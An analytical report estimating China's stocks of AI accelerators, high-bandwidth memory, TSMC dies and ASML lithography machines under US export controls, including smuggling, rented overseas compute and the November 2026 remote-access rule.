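Smugglers have supplied chips that neither government would have approved. C4ADS searched for these chips in Chinese procurement records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found 56 that universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The purchases were hidden inside larger contracts, and the orders went through companies that lacked the usual credentials. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 per chip, those shipments would contain about 450 chips.

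These numbers are very small, and C4ADS warns that they almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips named in the documents. It also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose owners may have ties to China. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, enough to buy at most 150,000 chips. The imports don't show that the hardware went on to China, and although the company was already under American scrutiny, no one had publicly settled the question.

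In SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) argue that the trade is far larger, estimating that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that Chinese customs record servers from Taiwan worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country that made it. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's.

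This shows that many servers reach China through third countries, but most servers are not AI servers and can be traded legally. Nanos and colleagues infer from prices that AI servers are among them. In the Indonesian and Malaysian data, the average value was $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which is too high for ordinary servers, and it had risen sharply in 2026. They estimate that the trade visible in public statistics was worth about $11 billion or more that year.

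At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, these chips would account for about 0.3 to 0.4 of the estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The rest has to come from earlier years or from SemiAnalysis's private data, which outsiders can't check. A high price doesn't prove that a server is restricted, because Chinese companies imported some H200s legally in 2026. Still, the statistics make it hard to believe that smuggling amounts to only a few hundred chips. Nanos and colleagues think the largest source is re-exports from the United States.

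Smuggling can continue after a cut-off, so a programme with a steady illegal supply needs a smaller reserve, though it has to accept high prices and uncertain deliveries. A government that tightens controls therefore has to reduce smuggling too, or the controls will hurt buyers who obey the law the most.

### Rented compute and the rule of November 2026

Chinese developers have also rented accelerators abroad. Over the past two years, Chinese internet companies have invested in data centres across Southeast Asia, partly to serve local customers and partly to get around the American chip ban (Yicai Global, *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, 2026). In 2026 Thailand approved a TikTok project worth $24.8 billion. Renting gave developers newer chips than they could legally import and became crucial for training their best models.

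The November 2026 licensing rule for foreign data centres is meant to close this route. BIS (2026) described the rule as bringing the treatment of remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. Linked data centres count together towards the threshold, so an operator can't stay under it by dividing a Chinese customer's work among them. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence before it turns them over to a Chinese developer, according to Morrison Foerster.

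Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. ByteDance can therefore probably keep using foreign data centres to choose which videos to show. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies can also still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

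Rented compute cannot be stockpiled, because unused accelerator time cannot be saved for later. A developer can sign a long contract and pay in advance, but the operator may lose the legal right to provide the compute. A developer that had installed the same chips in its own building in China would still have them after the cut-off.

However, a developer can keep the models it trains on rented chips. If a Malaysian data centre stops serving Chinese customers, the developer can still copy a model trained there to China and run it. The nearest equivalent to stockpiling is therefore to train models sooner. The new rule leaves a little time for this, as data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. But Morrison Foerster points out that the rule also makes contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal, so cautious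 operators may not want to take on extra Chinese work in the meantime.

The effects appeared within days. Nvidia told partners including Dell and Supermicro that it would temporarily suspend server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Yicai Global's source. Four loans totalling $7.8 billion, for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, ran into delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Nobody had reported a cancelled deal by the end of November.

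Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Losing rented compute hurt both developers almost at once, whereas they could have kept using the chips they already owned if they had only lost access to new ones.

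The largest companies are turning to domestic suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese products. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance on its own designs and on chips from Huawei and Cambricon. By early December none of them had settled on amounts, because they were waiting to see how strictly the American government would enforce the rule, which Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said "sets everyone back in China". Chinese factories already can't meet demand, so spending more on domestic chips won't quickly solve the shortage. Reuters' sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts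 of data-centre capacity.

The Chinese government objected the day after the announcement. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. The commerce ministry went further and threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The warning came days before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Trump, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026), so it may have been partly a bargaining position.

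### How much compute does China have?

CSIS estimated that China would have 4.6 million accelerators at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million for the United States. The Chinese total includes 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and related chips, and 1.9 million Huawei Ascends. (A heading in the same paper gives 4.8 million, but the parts add up to 4.59 million.) By this estimate, China would have 24 percent of the two countries' combined accelerators.

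Most of the Chinese total was a projection. CSIS based the H20 and Ascend figures on expected deliveries for 2024 and 2025, and during that period the H20 needed a licence that Nvidia did not at first have. CSIS left out smuggled chips because it could not quantify them, and it did not estimate how much compute Chinese companies rented abroad. Its figure is therefore closer to the number of chips China obtained legally or made at home than to the compute Chinese developers could use.

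Counting chips also overstates China's computing power. If an H20 has a tenth of an H100's power for training, 1.9 million H20s can do about as much training as 190,000 H100s. The H20s make up over 40 percent of China's chips but a much smaller share of its training capacity. For inference, Nikkei Asia put the H20 at a fifth of the H100, which would raise the equivalent to 380,000. No single conversion rate applies, because training depends heavily on calculation speed while inference often depends more on memory.

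CSIS argued that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one leading developer. It thought China already had enough to match the largest American training cluster of the time, xAI's in Memphis, which had about 100,000 accelerators. The comparison overstates China's position if it treats all accelerators alike, since China would need about a million H20s to equal 100,000 H100s. The H800s are much better suited to such a cluster, but several companies own them and would have to share. The Chinese government could probably force them to, but this would take compute away from their existing services.

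The biggest uncertainty comes from the chips CSIS left out. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts would mean 750,000 to one million restricted chips. If most are H100s or newer models, they could do four or five times as much training as all the H20s in the CSIS count. They might rival the training power of every chip Nvidia legally sold to China through the end of 2025, which is the equivalent of fewer than one million H100s even if every A800 and H800 counts as a full H100. Both calculations are rough, and the larger estimate depends heavily on private data. But they show that China's stock of Nvidia compute could be anywhere from slightly larger than legal sales suggest to about twice as large.

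Neither figure includes the H200s in Hong Kong. For training, 600,000 H200s would equal about six million H20s, more than three times as many as CSIS expected China to have. The H200s don't yet appear in the mainland's import statistics because Hong Kong is a separate customs territory. If the Chinese government lets them into the mainland, an estimate of China's compute for early 2027 could rise by hundreds of thousands of powerful chips without Nvidia making another sale.

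## Stocks of high-bandwidth memory and unpackaged chips

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its most capable accelerator in 2025, needs two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. The number that a company can build depends on whichever input runs out first:

*possible output = the smallest of D/d, H/h and P*

Here *D* is the number of usable dies, *d* the dies per accelerator, *H* the number of HBM stacks, *h* the stacks per accelerator, and *P* the number of accelerators that packaging plants can assemble in the period.

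Suppose a company has three million dies and eight million stacks, and can package two million accelerators a year. It has enough dies for 1.5 million 910Cs but enough memory for only one million, so it builds one million and has a million dies left over. Eight more stacks would let it finish another accelerator, while more dies would not increase its output, so in a shortage it will pay far more for memory than the cost of production.

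Grunewald and Akula (2026) write in *High-Bandwidth Memory* that each 910C has eight stacks, which fits the chip's 128 gigabytes of memory because the stacks Huawei bought hold 16 gigabytes each. Packaging also wastes some parts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, assumes that 80 percent of Huawei's packages work. If a failed package ruins everything inside it, each working 910C uses 2.5 dies and 10 stacks on average.

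### The memory purchases of 2024

By December 2024, the American government had been signalling for nine months that it would restrict HBM, which gave Chinese companies plenty of warning. Samsung was willing to sell to them because it had struggled to get its HBM into Western accelerators. Chinese customers accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, according to Reuters.

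The largest purchases came in December 2024, in the four weeks between the announcement of the HBM rule and its compliance deadline. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in that time.

Each of the seven million is a finished stack of several layers of memory, though news reports often call them "chips". By this estimate, Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks in total, which includes these seven million and 4.4 million sold earlier. Other suppliers and routes bring China's total to 13 million.

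Grunewald and Akula divide the total differently, attributing all 13 million stacks to Samsung, with six million bought before the announcement and seven million after it. Since both accounts reach the same total, Grunewald and Akula have probably counted the other suppliers' memory as Samsung's. Epoch AI also starts from 13 million, but the three matching figures aren't independent confirmations. Patel and colleagues, who argue for stricter controls, give the most detailed account, but it relies on data that outsiders can't fully check.

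At 11.4 million stacks, Samsung's memory would be enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs if Huawei got all of it and lost none in packaging. The packaging losses that Epoch AI assumes would reduce that to 1.1 million. Epoch AI also assumes that other Chinese companies took a fifth of the imported memory, which would leave Huawei enough for about 900,000.

The purchases were cheap relative to the chip production they made possible. Grunewald and Akula value the seven million stacks at over $1 billion, or roughly $150 each. At that price, the memory for one 910C would have cost about $1,200.

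### The dies from TSMC

In 2024 Huawei got around the 2020 ban on TSMC making its chips by buying about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies this way. The analyst Lennart Heim estimates about three million, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*.

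The 910C uses two of these dies, while its predecessor, the 910B, uses one. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, the 2.9 million dies are enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. If Huawei had used all the dies for 910Cs, it could have made 1.45 million.

| Stock | Amount | Needed per 910C | 910Cs possible before losses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TSMC dies | 2.9 million | 2 | 1.45 million |
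| HBM from Samsung | 11.4 million stacks | 8 | 1.43 million |
| HBM from all foreign sources | 13 million stacks | 8 | 1.63 million |

The two stocks match almost exactly. A 910B has 64 gigabytes of memory, or four stacks, so both models need four stacks per die. The TSMC dies would therefore require 11.6 million stacks, close to the number Samsung supplied. Huawei may have planned its memory purchases around the dies, or it may have bought as much memory as it could and matched the dies by chance.

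The balance didn't last, because Huawei had a domestic source of dies but hardly any domestic HBM. SMIC was increasing production on its 7-nanometre lines, which use imported DUV machines. Patel and colleagues expected it to have advanced capacity of at least 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and thought 20,000 or fewer would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies. They estimated that with unlimited memory, Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 instead of 805,000, and over five million in 2026.

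The Chinese government also seems to have considered HBM the scarcest part. In trade talks in 2025, it asked the United States to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography tools, according to Patel and colleagues.

Packaging is the least documented part of the formula. Epoch AI considers it a Chinese strength because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience packaging chips for foreign customers. But it treats its production estimates as upper limits because packaging or dies may be scarcer than memory. Notebookcheck describes the 910C as somewhat shoddily packaged and prone to heat problems, so Huawei's packaging losses could well exceed 20 percent.

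### How quickly Huawei used its stock

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 for 2025. The two years total about 1.3 million. CSIS assumed 1.9 million Ascends by the end of 2025 in its count of Chinese accelerators, so its count was probably about 600,000 too high.

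These shipments allow an estimate of how much memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the accelerators from both years contain about 2.0 million dies and 7.9 million stacks. If one package in five failed, Huawei would have used 2.5 million dies and 9.8 million stacks. The TSMC dies alone could have met the need for dies. If Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, only 0.6 million would have remained, enough for about 60,000 910Cs.

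Epoch AI estimates a much larger remainder, enough for 280,000 910Cs, or about 2.8 million stacks. Most of the difference comes from the 910Bs made earlier in 2024. Epoch AI subtracts only the memory used in late 2024 and 2025, which makes sense if Huawei built the earlier chips with memory it already had. Huawei used about half a million stacks a month for 910Cs in 2025, so even the larger remainder would last less than six months at that rate.

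Epoch AI estimates that HBM smuggled in 2025 left enough of the Samsung stock unused to make another 150,000 910Cs, bringing the possible total for 2026 to 430,000. It calls this estimate highly speculative because it inferred the quantity smuggled from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. Some of that memory may already be counted in the 13 million, because Patel and colleagues included other "methods of shipment" in their total.

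### Did the stock run out on schedule?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. Without more, they wrote, Huawei could not make even one million Ascend chips in 2026. They expected China's largest memory maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), to produce about two million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Notebookcheck reported a higher forecast of about a million 910Cs in 2026.

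Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, which is also the number that Huawei itself expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Epoch AI built its estimate up from the memory available for each model:

| Model | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---:|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
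| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The forecast that the stock would run out by the end of 2025 was therefore probably some months too early, though the shipment figures above are also consistent with so little being left by then that the forecast was nearly right. The forecast of fewer than one million Ascends was wrong for the total but right for accelerators with HBM, which account for only 750,000 units in the table.

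Huawei made up the rest by designing an accelerator, the 950PR, that doesn't need scarce HBM. It has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth, at 1.6 terabytes per second. Huawei intends it for *prefill*, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt before answering. Prefill takes a lot of calculation per byte of data moved, so slow memory hinders it less than it hinders *decode*, the stage in which the model writes its answer piece by piece. Huawei can save its HBM for the 950DT, which it designed for decode.

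According to TrendForce, Huawei calls the memory in both models its own HBM, named HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, and hasn't disclosed who makes it. Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR's memory is HBM, because its bandwidth is closer to that of LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, and because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM.

The scarcest-part formula assumes a fixed design, so this kind of substitution limits where it applies. A company that can't get more HBM may be able to build a different product without it. Counting accelerators then overstates how well the company has coped, because the 950PR is a poor replacement for a 910C in any work that depends on bandwidth.

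A stockpile can also become less useful when chip designs change. Samsung's memory was mostly older HBM2E in 16-gigabyte stacks, while even the smaller version of the 950DT needs four 24-gigabyte stacks with much higher bandwidth. Any HBM2E Huawei still has can be used in 910Cs but can't relieve the memory shortage for the 950DT.

### Domestic memory in late 2026

In several forecasts, Chinese HBM would take over in 2026. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had delivered samples of HBM3, two generations newer than HBM2, and planned to mass-produce it that year. By January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) was attributing delays to technical barriers and requirements to use domestic suppliers. A smaller company, JHICC, was making HBM2E, but in limited quantities.

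In February, Grunewald and Akula guessed that Chinese companies would make about seven million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each if 70 percent of the packages worked. These figures are consistent only if each "die" is a complete stack, so their forecast was more than three times the two million stacks that Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT.

Even the lower forecast now looks too high. According to a Reuters report cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, met specifications by late October. The market leader, SK Hynix, achieves around 70 percent. In tests, CXMT's memory also performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT still planned to start limited production within two months. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*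 (Hess, 2026) links this decision to China's memory shortage. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had already begun making HBM3E in small quantities.

*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume at the end of November. This makes Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators with domestic HBM doubtful. Those accelerators would need about a million working stacks. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator, so HBM3E that CXMT starts in December would not be in working accelerators until about May 2027. Without those 240,000 units, Huawei's total for 2026 would be closer to 1.26 million, with only about 500,000 using HBM.

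CXMT's difficulties are partly technical, but it has also devoted little of its capacity to HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that at the end of 2025 only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month were for HBM. They expected this to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 55,000 a year later. A worldwide shortage had made ordinary memory extremely profitable, and CXMT's operating margin was around 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026. By moving wafers to HBM, CXMT gives up some of that profit for a product that mostly fails its tests. Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to push it to move them anyway.

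### Why memory is still the bottleneck

The clearest sign that Huawei lacks a comfortable stock of suitable HBM is how it has dealt with its customers. It has asked some of them to find HBM themselves, according to a report by The Information cited in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). It has also told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, although neither company may legally sell that memory to China.

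Rising prices also support this. A broker in Shenzhen said that a unit of HBM3E cost several hundred dollars in late 2025 and about $4,000 a year later. By September 2026 Huawei had raised its indicated price for a 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Four stacks at the broker's later price would cost about $16,000, over 40 percent of the 950DT's price. Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX also raised their prices.

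The worldwide memory shortage explains some of the increase. But TrendForce reports that HBM on China's grey market typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay, so the controls must account for a large part of the increase.

High prices have kept smuggling HBM profitable even though much of the memory is lost. In one scheme described by The Information, a smuggler designs processors that are too weak for data centres, and packaging firms elsewhere in Asia attach Samsung or SK Hynix memory to them. American rules ban exports of HBM on its own but classify a package by its processor. The packages go to Hong Kong, and couriers take them across the border in luggage and car boots. Workshops on the mainland then heat them until the solder softens, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp in the process.

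The report gives no volumes, and Samsung and SK Hynix say they follow the export rules. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that exposure had stopped an earlier version of the scheme. Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 accelerators built with memory smuggled in 2026 would require at least 320,000 usable stacks, a small number compared with the seven million that Samsung shipped in December 2024.

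There is no public count of the foreign HBM still in China. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up the remaining stock during 2026, and TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) described foreign supplies in late November as diminishing. Little of the 2024 stock is probably left, and most of what remains is the wrong kind for Huawei's newer accelerators. China cannot legally replenish it because, according to CSIS, foreign companies may now sell China only the older HBM2, which buyers may not use in AI chips.

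Huawei plans to present its own HBM design at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027. The design has twice as many data connections per unit area as the memory that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, but nobody has shown that it is close to commercial production. Improving CXMT's yields would increase HBM output sooner than a new design would. If the share of good memory rose from 25 to 70 percent, the same wafers would produce almost three times as much usable memory. CXMT probably bought enough equipment before the controls to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, according to an analysis that Grunewald and Akula cite.

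## Stocks of lithography machines and the support they need

CXMT and SMIC can keep making memory and dies under export controls because they bought many of their machines before the controls took effect. One lithography machine can print enough dies for hundreds of thousands of accelerators a year, as long as the factory can keep it running.

Machines also hold their value better than chips, because export controls keep newer lithography machines from Chinese buyers and older ones stay useful. Chinese orders for ASML's NXT:1980i, an older design, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee obtained sales data from five toolmakers with a combined share of the world market estimated at 80 to 85 percent.

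A stockpiled lithography machine can't produce anything until it is installed, which the manufacturer's engineers normally do. A chipmaker that expects to lose their help therefore has good reason to have its machines installed early, even if it doesn't yet need the output.

### How DUV machines print 7-nanometre chips

A standard formula in optics gives the narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in a dense pattern:

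*line width = k × wavelength / NA*

*NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. *k* depends on the chipmaker's process and can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises *NA* to 1.35. The industry calls these *immersion* machines and those without the water *dry* machines. With *k* at 0.28, an immersion machine can print lines and gaps each about 40 nanometres wide, so the pattern repeats about every 80 nanometres.

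The "7-nanometre" label is a trade name and doesn't give the size of any particular feature. The densest wiring in such a chip repeats roughly every 40 nanometres, half the smallest spacing that an immersion machine can print in one exposure. EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print this wiring in one exposure.

Multipatterning gets around the limit in two main ways. The chipmaker can split the pattern between two masks, print and etch every other line, and then print and etch the lines in between. Or it can print one set of lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines. The remaining film forms twice as many lines at half the spacing. The second method needs fewer precisely aligned exposures, but it adds deposition and etching steps, and usually another exposure to cut the lines to length.

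The NXT:1980 series can make 14- to 16-nanometre chips with single exposures and 7- to 10-nanometre chips with multipatterning, according to Asia Times. The newer NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i can reach 5 nanometres and in some cases 3, though probably with lower yields, according to the House Select Committee.

Each extra pass in multipatterning takes machine time and risks ruining the chip. If the second set of lines is a few nanometres out of place, wires can touch or fail to connect. If each extra pass spoiled 1 percent of the dies, twenty extra passes would spoil 18 percent, and at 2 percent per pass they would spoil a third. Multipatterning also needs more etching, deposition and inspection tools for the same number of wafers, so a chipmaker preparing for a cut-off needs to stockpile those tools as well as lithography machines.

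### What Chinese chipmakers bought

The five toolmakers in the committee's study are ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Chinese customers spent $38 billion on their products and services in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. That was 39 percent of the five companies' worldwide revenue.

China's share of the lithography machines that ASML sold grew even faster:

| Share of ASML's machines sold to China, by number | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
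|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DUV immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

The increase was especially steep in late 2023, and in November Chinese imports of Dutch lithography machines were about ten times as high as a year earlier. The Dutch licence requirement had been in force since September, but the government had licensed some sales. By 1 January 2024 it had revoked licences for the NXT:2050i and 2100i, as Asia Times reported. Chinese orders for those two models then fell to zero, and buyers switched to the NXT:1980i, which most Chinese factories could still buy.

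China's share is smaller by revenue because ASML sells its far more expensive EUV machines elsewhere. China provided 36 percent of ASML's revenue in 2024. ASML expected China to account for a bit over 25 percent of its machine sales in 2025, but the final figure was about a third. By December 2026, China's share of its total sales was about 20 percent, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

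Purchases of other tools also grew. The committee's percentages imply that Chinese revenue at Lam Research, which makes etching, deposition and cleaning machines, rose from about $4.4 billion in 2023 to $6.3 billion in 2024. Lam's sales to companies already under American restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies restricted later, mostly in December 2024, rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that the companies restricted later were standing in for those already restricted. If so, restricting companies one at a time gave the Chinese industry time to equip others before they were restricted.

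Chinese companies under American restrictions also bought equipment from Dutch and Japanese suppliers, which generally did not need an American licence to sell it. In 2024, ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to Chinese companies that were restricted at the time of the sale, and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion. The three American companies together sold them $786 million.

### Stockpiling or ordinary expansion?

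The committee calls these purchases stockpiling, but its data cover only sales, not how many machines sat unused or arrived earlier than planned. The November 2023 surge is particularly hard to interpret because of the delivery lag. ASML's machines have taken up to about 18 months from order to delivery, so a machine that arrived that month could have been ordered in May 2022, five months before the big American rule and almost a year before the Dutch government announced its own. The Dutch controls can't have caused such an order, although they could have led the customer to press for faster delivery or ASML to ship to China first.

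But Chinese companies had feared a cut-off for much longer. The memory maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) began replacing American suppliers in 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, according to Nikkei Asia reporting cited by CSIS. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time. So some orders from 2021 and early 2022 were probably precautionary too.

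Many of the machines went to factories for older chips, which China was also expanding for commercial reasons. Dry machines can't print the densest layers of a 7-nanometre chip, yet China's share of ASML's dry machines rose from 36 to 64 percent in two years. The committee also found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown only a little since 2020, while its market share in older chips kept rising. Fear of controls can explain part of this, but so can subsidies and demand for chips in cars and appliances. State-owned companies, which can build factories well before they have customers, provided 69 percent of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024.

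Toolmakers reported some early buying. An executive at Lam Research described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers in August 2024, and CSIS notes that Chinese chipmakers had sped up purchases of spare parts as well as machines. A chipmaker that is only expanding would normally buy parts roughly in line with its number of machines, so a large stock of parts would be better evidence of preparation for a cut-off than machine purchases are, but no public source gives the size of Chinese chipmakers' parts stocks.

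Any estimate of early buying depends on how fast sales would have grown without it. The five toolmakers sold about $23 billion to China in 2022. If sales had then grown by 15 percent a year, they would have reached $30 billion in 2024, which leaves almost $8 billion, or a fifth of the actual total, as early buying. If normal growth were 29 percent a year, there would be no early buying to explain. China's share of ASML's sales later fell, which is consistent with early buying, but demand for AI chips also raised the company's sales elsewhere, which would have lowered China's share anyway.

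Lithography machines bought for ordinary expansion can serve as a partial reserve for making AI chips. An NXT:1980i bought for a factory that makes car chips, for example, can also print 7-nanometre layers. The committee warns that Chinese companies can move such tools to other factories, or use them to make more advanced chips than American regulators expect. Using the machines this way would reduce China's output of older chips, and moving one without the manufacturer's help would be difficult.

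### From machines to accelerators

The number of accelerators that a set of immersion machines can support each year is

*accelerators = machines × wafers per hour × 8,760 × productive share of the year ÷ exposures per wafer × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator*.

The table applies this to one machine making dies for Huawei's Ascend 910C. The figure of 2.5 dies per working accelerator allows for packaging losses at the rate Epoch AI assumes. The other inputs are assumptions. The number of dies per wafer is based on a die of about 665 square millimetres and a standard 300-millimetre wafer.

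| One immersion machine | Moderate case | Poor case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wafers exposed per hour | 250 | 250 |
| Productive share of the year | 60% | 40% |
| Immersion exposures per finished wafer | 40 | 60 |
| Finished wafers per year | 32,850 | 14,600 |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 80 |
| Yield of good dies | 40% | 20% |
| Good dies per year | 1.05 million | 234,000 |
| Dies per working accelerator | 2.5 | 2.5 |
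| Accelerators per year | 420,000 | 93,000 |

A real factory spreads the work over many machines, needs matching capacity in every other tool, and also makes other products, such as phone processors. But even the poor case gives almost 100,000 accelerators per machine. In the moderate case, three machines could print enough dies in a year to use up nearly all of the 13 million HBM stacks that China is thought to have bought. SMIC would need about 16 machines for the 45,000 advanced wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected it to be able to process by the end of 2025.

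Actual production has been much lower than this calculation allows. The American government assessed that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips domestically in 2025, according to the House Select Committee, while SemiAnalysis put the total at about 800,000. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since Huawei still had dies from TSMC to use that year. Even 800,000 would require only two machines in the moderate case, or nine in the poor one.

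The number of lithography machines therefore probably doesn't limit Chinese accelerator production today. Stopping further sales of NXT:1980i machines would do little to reduce production in the next year or two, though it would slow later growth. Stopping support for the machines already installed could have a much larger effect.

### What happens when the manufacturer leaves

ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines, replace parts and do preventive maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts think all of these tools would be inoperable within a year without them, but it expresses doubt that Chinese factories would stop production.

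One reason for doubt is that most of the engineers are Chinese. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire locally, and toolmakers often use subcontractors. If the manufacturers left, chipmakers could hire many of the same people at higher pay. But some specialised work on ASML's machines depends on staff from the Netherlands and elsewhere, and local engineers would lose access to the company's software updates and technical advice.

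Parts are harder to replace than people. The light source in a DUV machine is an excimer laser, which wears out and must be replaced regularly. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton usually supply it. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to provide a substitute, and unauthorised manufacturers already copy many other parts from leaked designs. The lenses should last much longer, but Chinese companies may be unable to replace them. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics, and ASML has said it would effectively have to stop business if Zeiss could no longer produce them. According to the House Select Committee, Chinese toolmakers lack optics of similar quality.

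Lithography machines would probably drift out of calibration before they broke down. Multipatterning needs successive patterns to line up within a few nanometres, so a machine that drifts slightly could ruin 7-nanometre chips while still printing older ones well. A chipmaker could respond by using its best machines for AI chips and the rest for simpler work, or by stripping some machines for parts. A large fleet bought for older chips would make this easier, even if those machines never printed an AI chip.

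Since October 2022, American companies and citizens have needed a licence to support Chinese factories that make advanced chips, including by servicing installed tools. SMIC has kept making 7-nanometre chips in the four years since, which is decent but imperfect evidence that etching, deposition and inspection tools can keep working without their manufacturer's support. BIS approved 110 of the 196 licence applications that one toolmaker submitted for sales to SMIC and its restricted affiliates from 2021 to 2024, although the committee thinks these were very likely not for advanced equipment. Chinese companies could also buy parts through intermediaries. Dutch and Japanese engineers also stayed, so no advanced Chinese factory is known to have run for years without ASML's support.

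If a fleet of 16 machines failed at a steady pace over one year, it would still do eight machine-years of work, enough for about 3.4 million accelerators in the moderate case. If instead a fifth of the remaining machines failed each year, about half would still be working after three years. Falling yields would reduce output in both cases. But even if all the machines failed within a year, the factory could print more dies than China has suitable memory for, as long as it gave AI chips priority from the start.

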